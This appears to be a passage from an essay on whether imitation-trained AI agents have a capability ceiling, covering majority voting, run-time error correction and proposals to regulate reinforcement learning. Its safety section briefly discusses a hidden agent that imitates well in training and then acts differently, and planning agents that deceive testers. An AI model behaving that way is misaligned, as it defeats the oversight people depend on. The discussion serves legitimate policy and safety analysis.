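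A majority vote explains the gain. Suppose a player finds the right move in critical positions 70% of the time and otherwise errs at random. That player gets ten critical moves in a row right about 3% of the time. A student that learns these probabilities exactly and samples from them does no better, but one that always picks the most common move gets all ten right. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues prove that in their setting, a student that samples from exactly learned probabilities can never beat the best demonstrator.

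Measurements in real games agreed with this account. Lowering the 1000-rated model's temperature to near 0 raised its estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per position on average, and by more than 5 points in some positions. So the low temperature helped most by preventing blunders at a few key moments. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%.

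The model capped at 1500 did not outperform its players. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that this is because its training games were less varied, and they did find less variety in the moves players chose in common positions. Stronger players may also share more of their mistakes, and a vote can't remove a mistake that most voters make. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues note that their study gives no evidence that a model can find moves none of its demonstrators would have found.

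On a long task, removing random mistakes lowers the per-step error, so a student can go longer without failing than a careless expert. But a low temperature can cause repetition loops, which were worst in Arora and colleagues' tests of GPT-2 when the model always chose the most probable token.

### Correcting errors at run time

Developers can also reduce errors without changing the model's weights, and they can use these methods with an imitation-only agent as with any other.

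Tests and error messages reveal mistakes, which the agent can then try to repair. Suppose an agent errs on 1% of turns and tests catch 90% of the errors in time for it to fix them. The remaining error rate is 0.1%, and the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time rises from 69 turns to 693. More retries won't increase that length, because the remaining errors are the ones the tests miss. Retries also can't fix an action that can't be undone, such as sending an email.

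Voting happens before the agent acts, so it can protect irreversible steps too. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied it to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Leading models working alone had failed with more than five or six disks.

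Their system has three parts.

- **Splitting**: each call to the model covers a single move. The model sees the strategy, the positions of the disks and the previous move, and it returns the next move and the new positions. No call sees the history of the run.
- **Voting**: for each move, the system keeps calling the model until one answer is ahead of every other by $k$ votes.
- **Discarding**: the system throws out any answer longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and calls the model again.

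If each call errs with probability $\epsilon$, and all the wrong votes go to the same alternative, the chance that the vote picks the right move is

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{\epsilon}{1-\epsilon}\right)^k}$$

The table applies this to an error rate of one in a thousand, roughly what the chosen model achieved on short answers.

| Required lead $k$ | Chance that a move goes wrong | Chance that all 1,048,575 moves are right |
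|---|---|---|
| 1 (no vote) | 1 in 1,000 | practically zero |
| 2 | about 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | about 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

Raising the required lead by one vote multiplies the number of steps that can be completed by about a thousand, while the cost of each step grows only in proportion to the lead. Meyerson and colleagues ran the full puzzle with a lead of 3, using GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that answers without long reasoning, and every move was correct.

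The model was probably not trained by imitation alone, because commercial models like it usually get some training with rewards. But the method only requires a model that gets each step right more often than wrong, and a behavior-cloned model could meet that condition.

Splitting also removes covariate shift in the history, much as hiding earlier attempts did for the testbench agent. *LEAD* (2026), which studies models that fail to recover during long puzzles, includes splitting among its baselines on the Towers of Hanoi and a puzzle about swapping rows of checkers.

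The million-step result depends on features that few tasks have. The prompt contained the strategy, so no call had to plan. The full state fit in a short list of disks. Every step had one right answer that different calls would write identically, so the system could count votes by exact match. The system didn't need a way to check moves against the rules, so a task's steps don't have to be checkable as long as voting can replace the check.

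A coding agent lacks most of these features. At turn 5 of the yamllint run, several files would have been reasonable to open, and ten calls might have produced ten different commands. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a model could judge whether two answers are equivalent. Longer steps are also a problem because whole sequences have to match. At an error rate of 1% per decision, two correct answers that cover a hundred decisions become rare, and the expected cost grows exponentially with the number of decisions per call.

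Voting also depends on errors differing between calls. In two runs over 10,000 sampled moves, the model got no move wrong both times. But in the full puzzle, a few moves were much harder than the rest for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, so discarding them removed many of the shared errors. If a model misreads a bug report the same way most of the time, voting lowers accuracy. When each call is right only 40% of the time and the wrong calls agree, a lead of 3 picks the right answer just 23% of the time.

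Meyerson and colleagues distinguish carrying out a plan from having the insight to make one, and claim success only for the first. They report promising early tests on multiplying long numbers, where the models also had to decide how to split the problem. They consider the main open question to be whether all important problems can be split this finely. Their result shows that error accumulation alone needn't limit a long task once someone has reduced it to small, uniform steps, but it is weak evidence about tasks where finding the steps is most of the work.

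### Imitation as the safer route

Whether imitation has a ceiling matters for regulation because some writers see imitation as the safer way to build advanced AI. The commenter who defended LeCun's argument under Yudkowsky's post said that if a model can't continue indefinitely without a human to keep it on track, we needn't fear a copy on a rented server doing a thousand years of research in a week. Someone replied that the model might need only contact with the outside world, not a human. Run-time correction supports that reply, since test results and votes can keep an agent on track without a person.

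Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, make the fullest case for imitation, which doesn't depend on drift. They argue that an advanced system trained to imitate humans would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever taken total control of humanity, and very few would accept extinction if they did. A system that took control and accepted extinction would therefore be imitating humans very poorly, and training pushes an advanced imitator to imitate them well. Cohen and Hutter advise regulators to restrict long-term planning agents and not to restrict imitators as heavily.

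This argument and the argument from drift support the same policy for nearly opposite reasons. If an agent that drifts is safe, it is because it fails at long tasks, whereas Cohen and Hutter's imitator is safe because it keeps behaving like a person. Severe drift weakens their guarantee when the agent has left the situations people recorded, and with mild drift the guarantee is stronger but the agent is also more capable, so a rule can't rely on both protections at full strength.

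Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) worked on this weakness earlier in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, noting that a single mistake during learning can lead to completely different events. Their imitator deliberately underestimates the probability of each action and, with the leftover probability, asks the demonstrator what to do. The requests become rare over time, and events that the demonstrator would hardly ever cause remain unlikely. But this imitator learns from states it reaches itself, as DAgger does, so a rule that allowed only plain cloning would forbid it.

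Cohen and Hutter devote most of their 2025 paper to answering arguments that imitation is dangerous. Yudkowsky had argued that a system able to simulate a human's planning must contain the ability to plan, and that this planner could pursue its own ends. They reply that the planner only computes what a person would do, and that nothing carries out its plans in the world. They also address an argument, adapted from work by Hubinger and colleagues, that a hidden agent could imitate well during training so that it can act differently afterwards. They answer that such an agent would contribute nothing to accuracy except approving the imitation, so training would tend to replace it with something simpler, but they hedge this answer because it depends on the design of the network.

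The strongest objection to Cohen and Hutter's case may be that humans are a poor standard of safety. Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, warn that AI with human-like agency could reproduce and amplify harmful human tendencies, including deception. They propose "Scientist AIs", designed to understand the world without pursuing goals in it. Cohen and Hutter's claim about extinction could survive this objection, because most harmful people don't want everyone dead. But their claim doesn't rule out fraud, sabotage or other harm short of extinction.

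Coding agents raise a further difficulty because their demonstrators are mostly not human. Cohen and Hutter's reasoning starts from what people do, so it doesn't carry over to a student that copies an AI trained with rewards. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues worried that AI-written text in the training data would make a predictor more likely to predict AI systems instead of people. Supervised fine-tuning on another model's runs trains a student to predict an AI system.

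### What a rule against reinforcement learning could assume

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, propose that governments ban developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them. They think such agents would have reasons to deceive people and that testing would probably not reveal the deception. Combined with lighter treatment for imitators, this proposal comes close to a rule that permits supervised fine-tuning on recorded runs but bars reinforcement learning. It differs from that rule because a model trained to copy a long-term planner's runs may learn to plan in much the same way.

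Under such a rule, one could reasonably assume that imitation-only agents will usually trail agents that also train with rewards. Training with rewards raised the scores of *SWE-Master*'s cloned students by a few points, and the difference could be larger on longer tasks, though nobody has measured it there. One could also assume that a student that copies every run of its teacher, without voting or selection, will rarely do better than the teacher.

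Policymakers who banned reinforcement learning could not assume a maximum task length, because the reachable length depends on the error rate, on recovery and on the software around the model, and a developer can improve all three without rewards. They also could not assume that demonstrators would be weak. If reinforcement learning continued in another country, or if recordings from existing reward-trained models stayed available, models trained by imitation could keep acquiring skills that the ban was meant to prevent. A ban that covered every developer would keep the limit closer to the abilities of the best demonstrators already built.

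The rule would also have to specify whose runs a developer may record. SWE-Hero's students solved many more tasks with repeated attempts than with one. A developer could therefore run a student many times on training tasks, keep the runs that pass and fine-tune the next student on them. The loss function would contain no reward, but test results would determine which behavior is strengthened, much as in reinforcement learning. A rule based only on the loss function would allow this, though repeating the cycle might not work well, since training on a student's own successes has given mixed results.

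Supporters of the rule can reply that it doesn't depend on imitation having a ceiling. Its purpose could be to stop training that rewards any strategy that works, including ones no demonstrator would have used. They can also say that a cloned agent stays closer to behavior that people can inspect in advance. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) give a reason not to settle for a milder restriction in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. They describe today's leading language models as reinforcement learning agents that training keeps close to a purely predictive model, and argue that this constraint is unreliable when the predictive model is Bayesian.

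Opponents can reply that an agent's abilities matter more than how it learned them. A cloned agent with tests, retries and voting may complete tasks that a reward-trained agent without them can't. In that case, regulators who judged capability by training method would restrict the weaker system and permit the stronger one. *Position* (2025) proposes regulating AI agents by the sequences of actions they take autonomously, a standard that would apply equally to both agents.
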